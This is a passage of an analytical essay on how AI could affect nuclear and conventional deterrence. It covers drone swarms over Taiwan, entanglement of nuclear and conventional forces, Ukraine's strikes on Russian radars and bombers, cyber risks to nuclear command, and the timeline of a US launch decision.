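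A poor cost ratio does not necessarily stop a rich country from building defences. The United States could outspend Russia several times over and might value a city far more than the interceptors that protect it. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI might also make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable, though that would depend on a large lead in AI.

### Weapons that avoid the defences

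A state can also attack by a route that interceptors do not cover, instead of sending more warheads through space. Missile interceptors cannot stop Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, flies below the altitudes where midcourse interceptors work. Hypersonic glide vehicles also fly lower than ordinary warheads for much of their route, and they can manoeuvre. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glide vehicle that first entered orbit. Such a weapon could approach from a direction that American radars do not face.

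A few such weapons could preserve a state's ability to retaliate even against perfect missile defences, as long as they survived the first strike and received the launch order. They could still fail, and a defender could look for other ways to stop them. Poseidon, for example, would have to get past underwater sensors and attack submarines.

Their effects on stability differ. At an illustrative speed of 100 km/h, Poseidon would take more than three days to cross 8,000 km of ocean. That is far too slow for a disarming strike, but fast enough to destroy a coastal city in retaliation. By Schelling's reasoning, this makes it less destabilising than a weapon that can destroy missiles before they launch. A warhead arriving from orbit in an unexpected direction could be used for a surprise attack on command posts. Sarmat, like other silo-based missiles with many warheads, gives Russia a reason to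 fire it early.

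## Conventional deterrence when armies use AI

Even a government that could never disarm a nuclear rival might fight a conventional war against it, and that war could turn nuclear, so nuclear stability depends partly on what stops conventional wars from starting. In the 2018 interview *Conventional Deterrence*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer defined conventional deterrence as persuading an adversary not to start a war because the expected costs and risks outweigh the expected benefits. According to Wikipedia's *Conventional Deterrence*, he mainly argues in his 1983 book that deterrence usually fails when a government wrongly believes it can win quickly and with few losses through a blitzkrieg, a fast thrust that makes the enemy's army collapse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits this claim well, since Moscow apparently expected Kyiv to fall within days.

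Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a territory at 100 and that a quick victory would cost it 20. If the quick victory fails, it faces a long war that would cost 150 and that it has an even chance of winning. If it gives a quick victory the probability b, attacking is worth

80b − 100(1 − b) = 180b − 100,

which is positive when b is above about 56 percent. A government that puts b at 40 percent will not attack. If it trusts untested software and puts b at 60 percent, it will attack, and if the true figure is still 40 percent it should expect to lose 28.

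AI can therefore weaken deterrence either by making quick victories easier or by making them look easier. Horowitz cites research linking overconfidence to war and miscalculation. He worries that a military might take more risks in a crisis because it overestimates how much AI has improved its surveillance. However, a RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology is rarely the main cause of deterrence failure. The risk was greatest when several technologies together aggravated older causes, which RAND thought might happen over the next two decades.

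### Numbers against quality

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI could change the answers to four questions: whether many cheap weapons beat a few excellent ones, whether forces can hide from an enemy searching for them, how much senior commanders should leave to local units, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber warfare. A Chinese attack on Taiwan is a useful test case for all four. China would want to win before American forces could arrive in strength, and RAND (2026) describes integrating AI into the Chinese military as one of Xi Jinping's top priorities.

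The argument about numbers uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War-era model of attrition. A force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the study's example of 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, against 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

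The ninefold advantage comes from a comparison of Germany's Me 262 jet with the American P-51D propeller fighter in 1945. The RAND team thinks it is about as large an advantage as anyone could have over a sophisticated rival. China's crewed J-20 costs about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so three of the robotic fighters would cost 36 percent less than one J-20. Because AI replaces the pilot, the robotic fighter needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

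The square law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the 950 drones arrive in two groups of 475, the 300 fighters defeat both groups and have about 200 left. Geography therefore matters. Taiwan's drones would already be on the island, while China's troops would have to cross a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest, probably in waves. But China can probably build far more cheap drones than Taiwan can, and American reinforcements would have to travel much further than Chinese ones.

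### Stopping a landing, and firing first

Suppose that an invasion fleet has 200 transport ships and that Taiwan has 3,000 attack drones, or 15 for each ship. All the numbers here are invented. If jamming and gunfire leave each drone with a 2 percent chance of stopping its ship, about 148 ships arrive. If AI guidance raises that chance to 8 percent by keeping the drones on target despite the jamming, about 57 arrive. A Chinese commander who expected only 57 ships to arrive could hardly promise a quick victory.

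China could try to destroy the drones before they take off. If an opening strike destroyed 60 percent of them, each ship would face six drones instead of 15, and about 121 ships would arrive even with the better guidance. AI that finds targets quickly makes such a strike more effective, so AI can strengthen the defence while also giving the attacker more to gain by striking first.

The square law increases the reward for striking first. If two equal forces of 500 aircraft meet in the air, they destroy each other. If one side first destroys 150 of the other's aircraft on the ground, it can then destroy the remaining 350 in the air and have about 357 of its own left. When both sides can do this, they are in the position of Wohlstetter's gunfighters, though with conventional weapons. A defender can escape this position by spreading its forces among many small sites, which is easier with cheap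 drones than with large aircraft that need runways.

### Hiding, command and cyber

The value of striking first also depends on whether the attacker can find the defender's weapons. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND team expects AI to thicken the fog of war, if anything. Software could run decoys and false radio traffic, as it might for mobile launchers, and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The team calls such systems "fog of war machines".

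Part of the argument is that combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, a type for which nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. If three sensors each report ten vehicles, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match up the reports. Software can often find a good answer without trying every combination, so this is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Deception works better when decoys make many wrong answers look as good as the right one.

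According to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's AI. They also practise spotting their own machines' mistakes.

Deception can help an attacker as well as a defender. If Taiwan hides its launchers, an opening strike achieves less, but if China hides its preparations, Taiwan may not disperse those launchers in time. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a warning from an American special operations leader that such deception makes a large war more likely. To deter an attack, a defender also has to let its adversary know that it has hidden something. Drones that Beijing did not know about might win the battle for Taiwan, but they would not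 deter China from attacking.

The RAND team expects AI to favour a mix of central and local command, in which senior leaders still set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, because each level knows things the other does not. This matters for Taiwan because, according to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes. China would gain less from such an attack if American units could fight without constant orders. But local commanders might escalate in ways their leaders would have forbidden.

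The RAND team is fairly optimistic about cyber defence. Attackers now need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers write code with far fewer flaws. However, an attacker who takes over the AI that monitors a network could gain access to the whole network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the arguments and leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Even if AI favours defenders in the long run, old military software will stay in use for years, and an attacker needs to disable it for only the first few days of a war.

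These findings suggest that AI will make a quick victory harder more often than easier, provided that the defender has bought large numbers of cheap weapons, dispersed them and trained its units to operate without orders. Many militaries have not done so. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adopting AI in the American armed forces, using autonomous drones as the example. The danger may be greatest when an attacker has reorganised and the defender has not, especially if the attacker expects the defender to catch up soon.

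### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

A nuclear-armed state that is losing a conventional war may threaten to use nuclear weapons to stop the fighting. Su, Wan and colleagues note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that nuclear-armed states have begun to include the threat from advanced conventional weapons in their nuclear doctrines. The United States is also preparing for this danger. Elbridge Colby, now the under secretary of war for policy, said in August 2026 that Washington would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" that might help it manage escalation, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

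This complicates the case for defending Taiwan with drones. If China expects the drones to sink its fleet, it will probably not attack. But if it attacks anyway and loses most of the fleet in three days, its leaders must either accept a humiliating defeat or escalate. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but nobody can be sure it would keep that pledge after such a defeat. A strong defence can therefore make war less likely but more dangerous if it occurs. The lower chance of war usually justifies the added danger, but only if the attacker understands how strong the defence is.

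Nuclear weapons can also encourage conventional fighting. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight at lower levels. The Atlantic Council's *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (2020), citing the political scientist Glenn Snyder, calls this the stability-instability paradox. Mearsheimer makes a related point about Taiwan in Oxford Political Review's *This is an issue that makes me very nervous* (2023). He finds war there easier to imagine than a Cold War clash in Europe, because it would not involve huge armies meeting on the mainland with thousands of nuclear weapons. He also thinks China and the United States are both deeply committed to their positions on the island.

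The arithmetic is the same as in Schelling's competition in risk-taking. Suppose a state would gain 10 units from a limited attack and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The attack is worthwhile if the chance of nuclear escalation is below 1 percent, so a leader who puts it at 0.5 percent will attack. If AI makes fighting so fast that the chance rises to 3 percent, a leader who knows this will hold back, but one who still believes the old figure will attack, with an expected net loss of 20. AI that makes war harder to control could therefore deter some limited wars, but only if leaders recognise the danger beforehand.

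A losing state's nuclear threat should discourage its enemy from attacking, but under the stability-instability paradox, the enemy may doubt the threat and attack anyway. An attacker might try to get around the threat by seizing something small before the victim can respond. The victim would then have to choose between accepting the loss and risking nuclear war to reverse it. This is another reason faster targeting and planning could tempt an attacker, even one with no hope of winning a long war.

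### War at machine speed

Horowitz describes how speed itself could push a state towards nuclear use. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, spoke in 2015 of operating at "machine speed", so that one's side could act before the enemy had decided what to do. CSIS says AI now shortens some military decisions from days to minutes. A government facing such an opponent may fear losing so fast that it would have no time for a reasoned decision about using nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise local commanders in advance to fire them.

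Suppose an army can hold its position until it has lost half its strength. It can hold for about 13 days if it loses 5 percent of its remaining strength each day, and for about three days if it loses 20 percent. If its leaders need two days to confirm reports from the front, consult allies and send a warning, they have about 11 days left in the slower war and about one in the faster war.

Horowitz also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, because the situations in which a state might use nuclear weapons usually involve battlefield setbacks. Planners have therefore already considered short deadlines and great stress. Even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state whose army has collapsed may still have its missile submarines. He makes an exception where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems,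 because conventional attacks could then put the nuclear forces at risk.

This counterpoint is convincing for a state with a secure second strike and leaders who follow their plans. It is weaker if leaders cannot tell how badly they are losing. A plan can specify what to do after a defeat, but leaders must still decide whether a sudden loss of contact with the front means defeat or a broken network. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists further worries from the literature, including "flash wars" that autonomous weapons escalate before people can intervene, and planners who rely on software recommendations they cannot explain. These arguments are speculative, and the evidence for them is thin.

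### Evidence from a wargame and recent fighting

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a crisis between militaries with many autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, concludes from the game that humans will have to deter machines as well as each other, and that machines will have to deter humans and one another. That could be a problem if, for example, a commander pulls back ships to show restraint and the other side's software treats the gap as an opportunity.

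The wargame is now mainly of historical interest. The players had to imagine how the machines would behave, and a different scenario or group of players could have produced a different result. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Perry World House notes that the fighting escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. The crisis fits the stability-instability paradox, because nuclear weapons did not prevent a serious conventional clash. It also fits the more reassuring view that fear of nuclear war helps keep such clashes short, and one crisis is not enough evidence to decide between the two.

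The crisis could have escalated just as fast without AI, because the two countries share a border and aircraft and missiles can reach important targets within minutes. AI may have helped with intelligence or the choice of targets, but the same strikes would have been possible without it. The crisis is also a poor test of Mearsheimer's claim, since neither government was trying to conquer the other's territory.

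In the war in Ukraine, AI helps drones reach their targets despite jamming. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, usually as the drone nears its target. NDU Press (2026) describes a Ukrainian solution: the operator selects the target on camera while the drone is still outside jamming range, then image-recognition software locks on to the target and steers the drone the rest of the way. More expensive weapons have been able to do something similar since the 1970s, but the American startup Auterion and the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone have now partnered to mass-produce the technology.

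In this case, AI contributes only to the last part of the flight. The drone otherwise relies on cheap motors, cameras and explosives, and a person still finds the target. But if jamming would otherwise stop most drones, software that defeats it could multiply the number that hit, as in the Taiwan example. Large gains in speed do not always require advanced AI. NDU Press also describes the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to direct fighters towards German bombers. It saved several minutes each time and raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude.

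The war in Ukraine also suggests that drones and AI do not make quick victories easy. Both sides have used them in huge numbers, and neither has won quickly. Drones that watch the front make it hard to assemble a large force for a surprise attack. However, Russia and Ukraine both had time to adapt after the first weeks of the war, and Taiwan might not if it were attacked.

The strongest evidence on AI-assisted targeting comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds. If 20 officers were checking targets at any given time, each could spend about 29 minutes on a target.

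The figure does not show how many of those targets the command would have found without AI. The United States had watched Iran for decades, and planners with time to prepare can start a campaign with a long target list even without AI. AI probably helps more after the first strikes, when the enemy moves its forces and the list goes out of date. Even then, AI could not speed up the campaign beyond the rate at which missiles and aircraft could strike the targets.

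Fast targeting did not bring a quick political victory either. Perry World House says American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and pressure Tehran into giving up its nuclear programme have not succeeded so far. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign does not show how a nuclear-armed state would react to an attack on a thousand targets in a day. Attacking China would be much harder than attacking Iran, and China could retaliate against American bases and cities.

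*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) gives a reason to be careful about extending these results to a larger war. AI has mostly succeeded in commercial settings, where good data are plentiful, whereas war is confusing and the enemy is trying to mislead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise argues that new technology transforms warfare only when militaries also change their systems, methods and organisation, and it doubts that AI will fundamentally transform warfare. Epic Fury seems to weaken that doubt, at least for planning and targeting. But a military that had used AI mainly against a weaker opponent could easily overestimate how well it would work against a strong one, which is the kind of mistake Mearsheimer thinks starts wars.

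## Non-nuclear attacks that reach nuclear forces

A conventional attack can damage nuclear forces even when the attacker is not targeting them. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) defines entanglement as interactions between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains. The most important interactions here occur when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, bases or command systems, so that an attack on one affects the other.

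Nuclear and conventional command systems overlap when they share satellites, radars and transmitters. American early-warning satellites and radars would warn of a nuclear attack, and they also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. Acton (2019) adds in *For Better or for Worse* that the United States cut back-up equipment after the Cold War to save money, so each remaining part matters more.

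Chinese crews can reportedly switch the DF-26 missile quickly between nuclear and conventional warheads. It can reach Guam, so American planners would want to destroy it in a war over Taiwan. Talmadge (2021) points out in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* that each launcher destroyed would leave China with one fewer that can fire nuclear missiles, whatever it was carrying at the time. The older DF-21 comes in separate nuclear and conventional versions, but the brigades that operate them belong to the same bases and may share depots, roads and communications.

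Nuclear and conventional forces can also overlap by sharing a location. Russia keeps nuclear-capable bombers at the same airfields as other aircraft. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), the Russian contributors attribute this to cost and administrative convenience, not to a plan to shield conventional forces behind nuclear ones. The Chinese contributors, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, think that China didn't plan its overlaps for protection either, but that it has since noticed the benefit and is reluctant to give it up.

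### Deliberate, incidental and misread attacks

Talmadge defines conventional counterforce as the use of conventional weapons to degrade, destroy or endanger another state's nuclear arsenal. Her definition covers both deliberate attacks and accidents, which pose different problems.

A deliberate non-nuclear attack aims to weaken the enemy's nuclear force. Russian leaders have long worried that the United States could attempt this with precision missiles, backed by missile defences. The Russian contributors to *Entanglement* doubt that such an attack would work. They suspect the leaders' real concern is that a threat of massive nuclear retaliation might not be credible enough to deter an attacker who had used only conventional weapons.

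Incidental damage comes from attacks with a conventional purpose. For example, the United States might bomb a Russian early-warning radar to protect its own satellites, and so blind part of Russia's nuclear warning system.

A non-nuclear attack that does very little damage may still be misread as preparation for a nuclear one. Suppose China destroys American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past the defences of a base in Japan. Washington would be less able to detect a nuclear attack and might conclude that one is coming. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this misinterpreted warning. It could happen even though the United States has little reason to fear losing its nuclear weapons, since its submarines would survive.

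Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". American plans for nuclear war include attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do, and those attacks depend on satellites and other sensors. If China began destroying the sensors, a president might feel pressure to launch the attacks while they were still possible. Acton later added a preface stressing that he doesn't think such attacks would succeed against Russia or China. But leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, perhaps because they did not fully understand how poor it was.

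### Hunting submarines near China

The United States could endanger China's missile submarines while trying only to protect its own ships. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to sink Chinese attack submarines, which threaten American ships. But those submarines also protect China's missile submarines, so sinking them would leave the missile submarines more exposed. Talmadge adds that China uses the same shore-based transmitters to communicate with both types of submarine. The transmitters are large, fixed, and possible to locate from their signals, so the United States would probably disable them as part of the naval battle. Beijing could then no longer send a launch order to its missile submarines, and Talmadge thinks it very unlikely that China would let their captains fire on their own authority.

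American crews might also sink a missile submarine by mistake. Suppose 20 attack submarines and four missile submarines are in the same waters, and American crews cannot tell them apart and sink ten at random. The chance that all four missile submarines survive is only about 9 percent. In practice, crews could often tell the types apart by sound, and missile submarines would probably keep away from the fighting. But Acton and colleagues worry that navies will use underwater drones more aggressively than crewed submarines, because no crew is at risk.

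How Beijing interprets its losses depends on what it expects to lose in a purely conventional war. Suppose Chinese leaders start with a 5 percent suspicion that Washington means to destroy their nuclear deterrent, and think a campaign to do so would hit the transmitters 90 percent of the time. Losing the transmitters raises their suspicion to only 7 percent if they think an ordinary naval campaign would hit them 60 percent of the time, but to 32 percent if they think it would do so 10 percent of the time.

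Several losses together are more alarming than one. If China lost its transmitters, escorts and coastal radars, and each loss was independently 1.5 times as likely in a disarming campaign as in an ordinary one, the probability it assigned to a disarming campaign would rise from 5 to about 15 percent.

Some American statements could feed that suspicion. Stefanick notes that high-level American strategy documents no longer explicitly call for threatening missile submarines, as they did in the 1980s. But in 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's armed missile submarines were a capability that "must be countered", and a 2020 article reported that the US Navy was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines in their bastions. Russia could therefore see a hunt for its attack submarines in the Barents Sea as a threat to its missile submarines too. Limiting the hunt in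 these waters could reduce that risk, but it would leave American ships in more danger.

China could lose all its missile submarines and still retaliate, because most of its warheads are for land-based missiles. Talmadge accepts that Chinese leaders may already consider these submarines vulnerable and not be greatly alarmed by their loss. She worries more about China also losing DF-26 launchers and air defences while American attacks on its communications leave Beijing unsure what it still has.

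### How likely China is to escalate

Talmadge thinks Chinese leaders in that position might use a few nuclear weapons, for example against American air bases or over empty sea as a warning. She acknowledges that this is her own deduction, and that Chinese experts often say China would not fight that way.

Her main historical example is China's 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, in which Lin Biao put China's nuclear weapons on alert. Chinese leaders had started the fighting believing that nuclear weapons would be irrelevant. They dismissed Soviet threats until they learned that Moscow had discussed nuclear attack plans with other countries. Three times they were convinced that an attack was imminent, and they even suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. Archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to attack. The crisis shows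 how quickly a government's fears can grow, but it is also evidence of restraint, because China ended it by negotiating.

Talmadge herself describes the risk of Chinese nuclear use as "very low in absolute terms", though growing. Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral, objects in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that she overlooks how high the nuclear threshold would be. The World (2019) reports that Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community, who also thought that a conventional war with the United States was unlikely to turn nuclear. They reasoned that neither side would risk using nuclear weapons because any use would quickly lead to all-out war. Acton and colleagues find this confidence dangerous because leaders who do not believe in accidental escalation will do less to prevent it and, in a war, are more likely to assume the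 worst about ambiguous events.

China's arsenal has also grown since Talmadge testified in 2021, when it was in the low hundreds. A larger force should make Beijing less afraid that conventional attacks could disarm it, but more launchers that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads would give the United States more chances to hit nuclear forces by accident.

Talmadge's study of three Cold War cases, *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), largely casts doubt on the idea that new technology is the main cause of escalation that would not otherwise have happened. Governments' aims and war plans seem to matter more. Acton's example of the Baltic states fits this view. NATO has few troops there, so in a war the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time for reinforcements. A larger garrison would reduce the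 need for those strikes without any change in technology. Similarly, AI that can find DF-26 launchers adds to the danger only if commanders decide to attack them. However, three Cold War cases are limited evidence about AI, and planners may add targets because a new capability makes them possible to strike.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of Russia's early-warning radar sites. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea, but no visible damage to the radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Ukrainian sources said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces and weapons. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) cites calculations by Acton that cast doubt on this claim. Because of the Earth's curvature, Armavir could help detect Ukrainian ballistic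 missiles only over a narrow area that includes Crimea, while Orsk faces Kazakhstan. Washington told Kyiv it was concerned, and a Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response".

Ukraine did far more damage on 1 June 2025. It launched 117 drones from containers close to the air bases they attacked, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). Ukraine first claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane, all at the Belaya base in Siberia and the Olenya base in the Arctic.

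The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear or conventional missiles. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) reports that several were already loaded with conventional missiles for use against Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to destroy aircraft that were also part of Russia's nuclear deterrent.

AI seems to have played only a small part. Ukraine's security service said some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, but TWZ could not confirm this. The operation depended much more on a year and a half of preparation and on getting the containers close to the bases. Liang's account of the radar strikes does not mention AI.

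Both attacks arguably met a condition for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the current version and dates from November 2024, between the two attacks. It allows for nuclear use if an adversary attacks critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt retaliation by Russia's nuclear forces. According to Atlas News' *Ukraine Targets Key Russian Missile Radar Station* (2024), the doctrine in force in May 2024 already covered such attacks.

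The revision also lowered the threshold for responding to conventional aggression. Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the 2020 version required a threat to the state's existence, whereas the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The doctrine also allows nuclear use in response to a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border, but the drones in the bomber attack took off inside Russia. Meeting any of these conditions only makes nuclear use possible, and the president decides whether to order it. The doctrine is designed to leave adversaries uncertain about when and where Russia would act.

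Russia responded conventionally to the attack on its bombers. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) reports that commanders moved most of the remaining bombers to the Far East, mainly to a base about 8,000 km from the war zone. A typical mission then took about 23 hours, up from four or five. The bombers still flew more missions, and Russian attacks on Ukraine rose from an average of about 90 drones and missiles a day in January to 140 in August. The longer flights may hurt Russia later, because eight or nine such missions would use up the 200 hours that a Tu-95MS can reportedly fly in a year.

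The two attacks show that a nuclear-armed state can absorb limited damage to its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, even when its doctrine would allow it to. They are much weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia's silos, mobile launchers and submarines were still intact, and Ukraine's motive for attacking the bombers was obvious. If American missiles had destroyed the same aircraft, Moscow would have had to consider whether the United States would attack its silos next.

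Two cases are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If each attack had a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be an 81 percent chance that neither did. Acton said in Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia’s War on Ukraine* that the Armavir strike probably wouldn't cause a nuclear war, but that the probability has to be multiplied by the consequences. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an attack that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of war causes 100,000 deaths on average. That is a large risk to take to damage a radar of limited military value. Destroying bombers that were firing missiles at Ukraine is easier to justify.

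### Bunkers, aircraft and satellites

An attacker who cannot find every nuclear weapon might try to block the order to use them. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some nuclear powers have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI makes little difference to these bunkers because the hard part is destroying them, not finding them. But a bunker needs working cables and antennas to send orders out.

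Airborne command posts survive by moving. The Earth's curvature hides distant aircraft from ground radar, which can detect a plane at an altitude of 10 km only within about 400 km. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker target these aircraft more precisely. Acton worries that long-range hypersonic interceptors could one day threaten them too.

Warning and communication satellites have traditionally been few, large and expensive. Fetter and Sankaran expect large constellations of small satellites to make nuclear command harder to disable. An attacker who destroyed 80 percent of a constellation would leave one satellite if it had five large ones, but 100 if it had 500 small ones. However, if conventional forces use the same constellation, an enemy has a reason to attack it even in a conventional war. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) also note the risk to satellites that serve both nuclear and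 conventional forces, especially where the warning systems for the two are mixed.

### Cyber attack and software flaws

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders might have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. The Pentagon has since found serious flaws in newer weapons, including the next generation of missile submarines.

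Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, hoping to disrupt Ukrainian command. Ukraine mounted a strong defence anyway. Fetter and Sankaran count more than 100 other cyber attacks on satellite infrastructure during the war, none of them as sophisticated, and suggest that such attacks may work only once, when the victim doesn't expect them.

Since 2024, AI has become much better at finding flaws in software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender have the same chance of finding each one. The attacker can use only flaws it has found and the defender has not fixed. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the attacker has about nine to use. If AI raises both chances to 50 percent, the attacker has about 25. At 90 percent the number falls back to about nine, and at 99 percent to about one. AI could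 therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, even if both always had equally good tools.

Defenders also have advantages that this model leaves out. They can inspect their own code, while an attacker may have to guess at secret systems, some of which use little digital technology. But defenders must test each repair carefully before using it in a nuclear command system, and an attacker can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

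To block retaliation, an attacker who finds a flaw would probably also need to keep hidden access to the network until the moment of the strike, and the other side might discover that access first. A government that finds foreign code in its command system may not be able to tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. As AI finds more flaws, it will probably also uncover more of these intrusions, including harmless ones that look alarming in a crisis.

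The attacker cannot test the attack on the real network either, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear strike. It can build a replica, but only from what it knows about a closely guarded system. AI could test thousands of versions of the attack on the replica, but the tests would not reveal a back-up line that the attacker's spies had missed. Fetter and Sankaran therefore doubt that cyber weapons would do much to tempt a state into a first strike, although a state that had already decided to strike might use them to improve its odds. Winter-Levy thinks they could also delay retaliation, giving the attacker time to look for launchers and submarines.

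Nuclear-armed states protect themselves with several networks that use different frequencies and software. Suppose a launch order can travel by five routes, and a cyber attack has a 70 percent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all five is about 17 percent if the routes are independent, but could be as high as 70 percent if they share one piece of flawed software.

Standing orders can make retaliation possible even if every communications route fails. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. (Russia's Perimeter system had a similar purpose.) An attacker doesn't know the letter's instructions. Under the break-even formula and invented figures used earlier, even with only a 50 percent chance that the letter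 orders retaliation, the prize must be worth about 1,020 units to justify an attack, more than the 1,000 units of damage that retaliation would do. But the commander has to judge when to open the letter, and after a cyber attack on communications, it could be hard to tell whether London was silent because Britain had been destroyed or because its transmitters had failed.

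## Warning and decision time

An attack on command systems would do the most harm while leaders were working out whether nuclear missiles were on their way. Even with every system working, they would have very little time. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and sensors, staff and launch crews need most of that time.

### From launch to order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) times each step from a Russian launch to the American response. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what AI could add.

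| Minutes after launch | Step | What AI could shorten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust | Very little |
| 1–4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | Comparing signals, checking for faulty sensors |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers | A little, though people still have to reach a phone |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Preparing the summary |
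| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update the likely targets | Predicting the targets, but not the wait for the radars |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Comparing options |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out | Perhaps a minute |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and prepare to launch | Little, without removing human checks |
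| 22–27 | Silo-based missiles launch | Nothing |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | |

The president therefore has about seven minutes to deliberate. Senior advisers should be on the call, but Blair says some have failed to join in time during exercises and real alerts. Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but that figure subtracts only the launch procedures from the half hour. Detection, assessment and briefing would reduce it further.

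*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study requested by Congress, objects to describing the decision process as a sequence that ends in a launch. It says a president would go back and forth between assessing the situation and considering options, and could always decide not to fire. That is true, but a president who wants to launch the silo-based missiles before they are hit still has no more time to decide.

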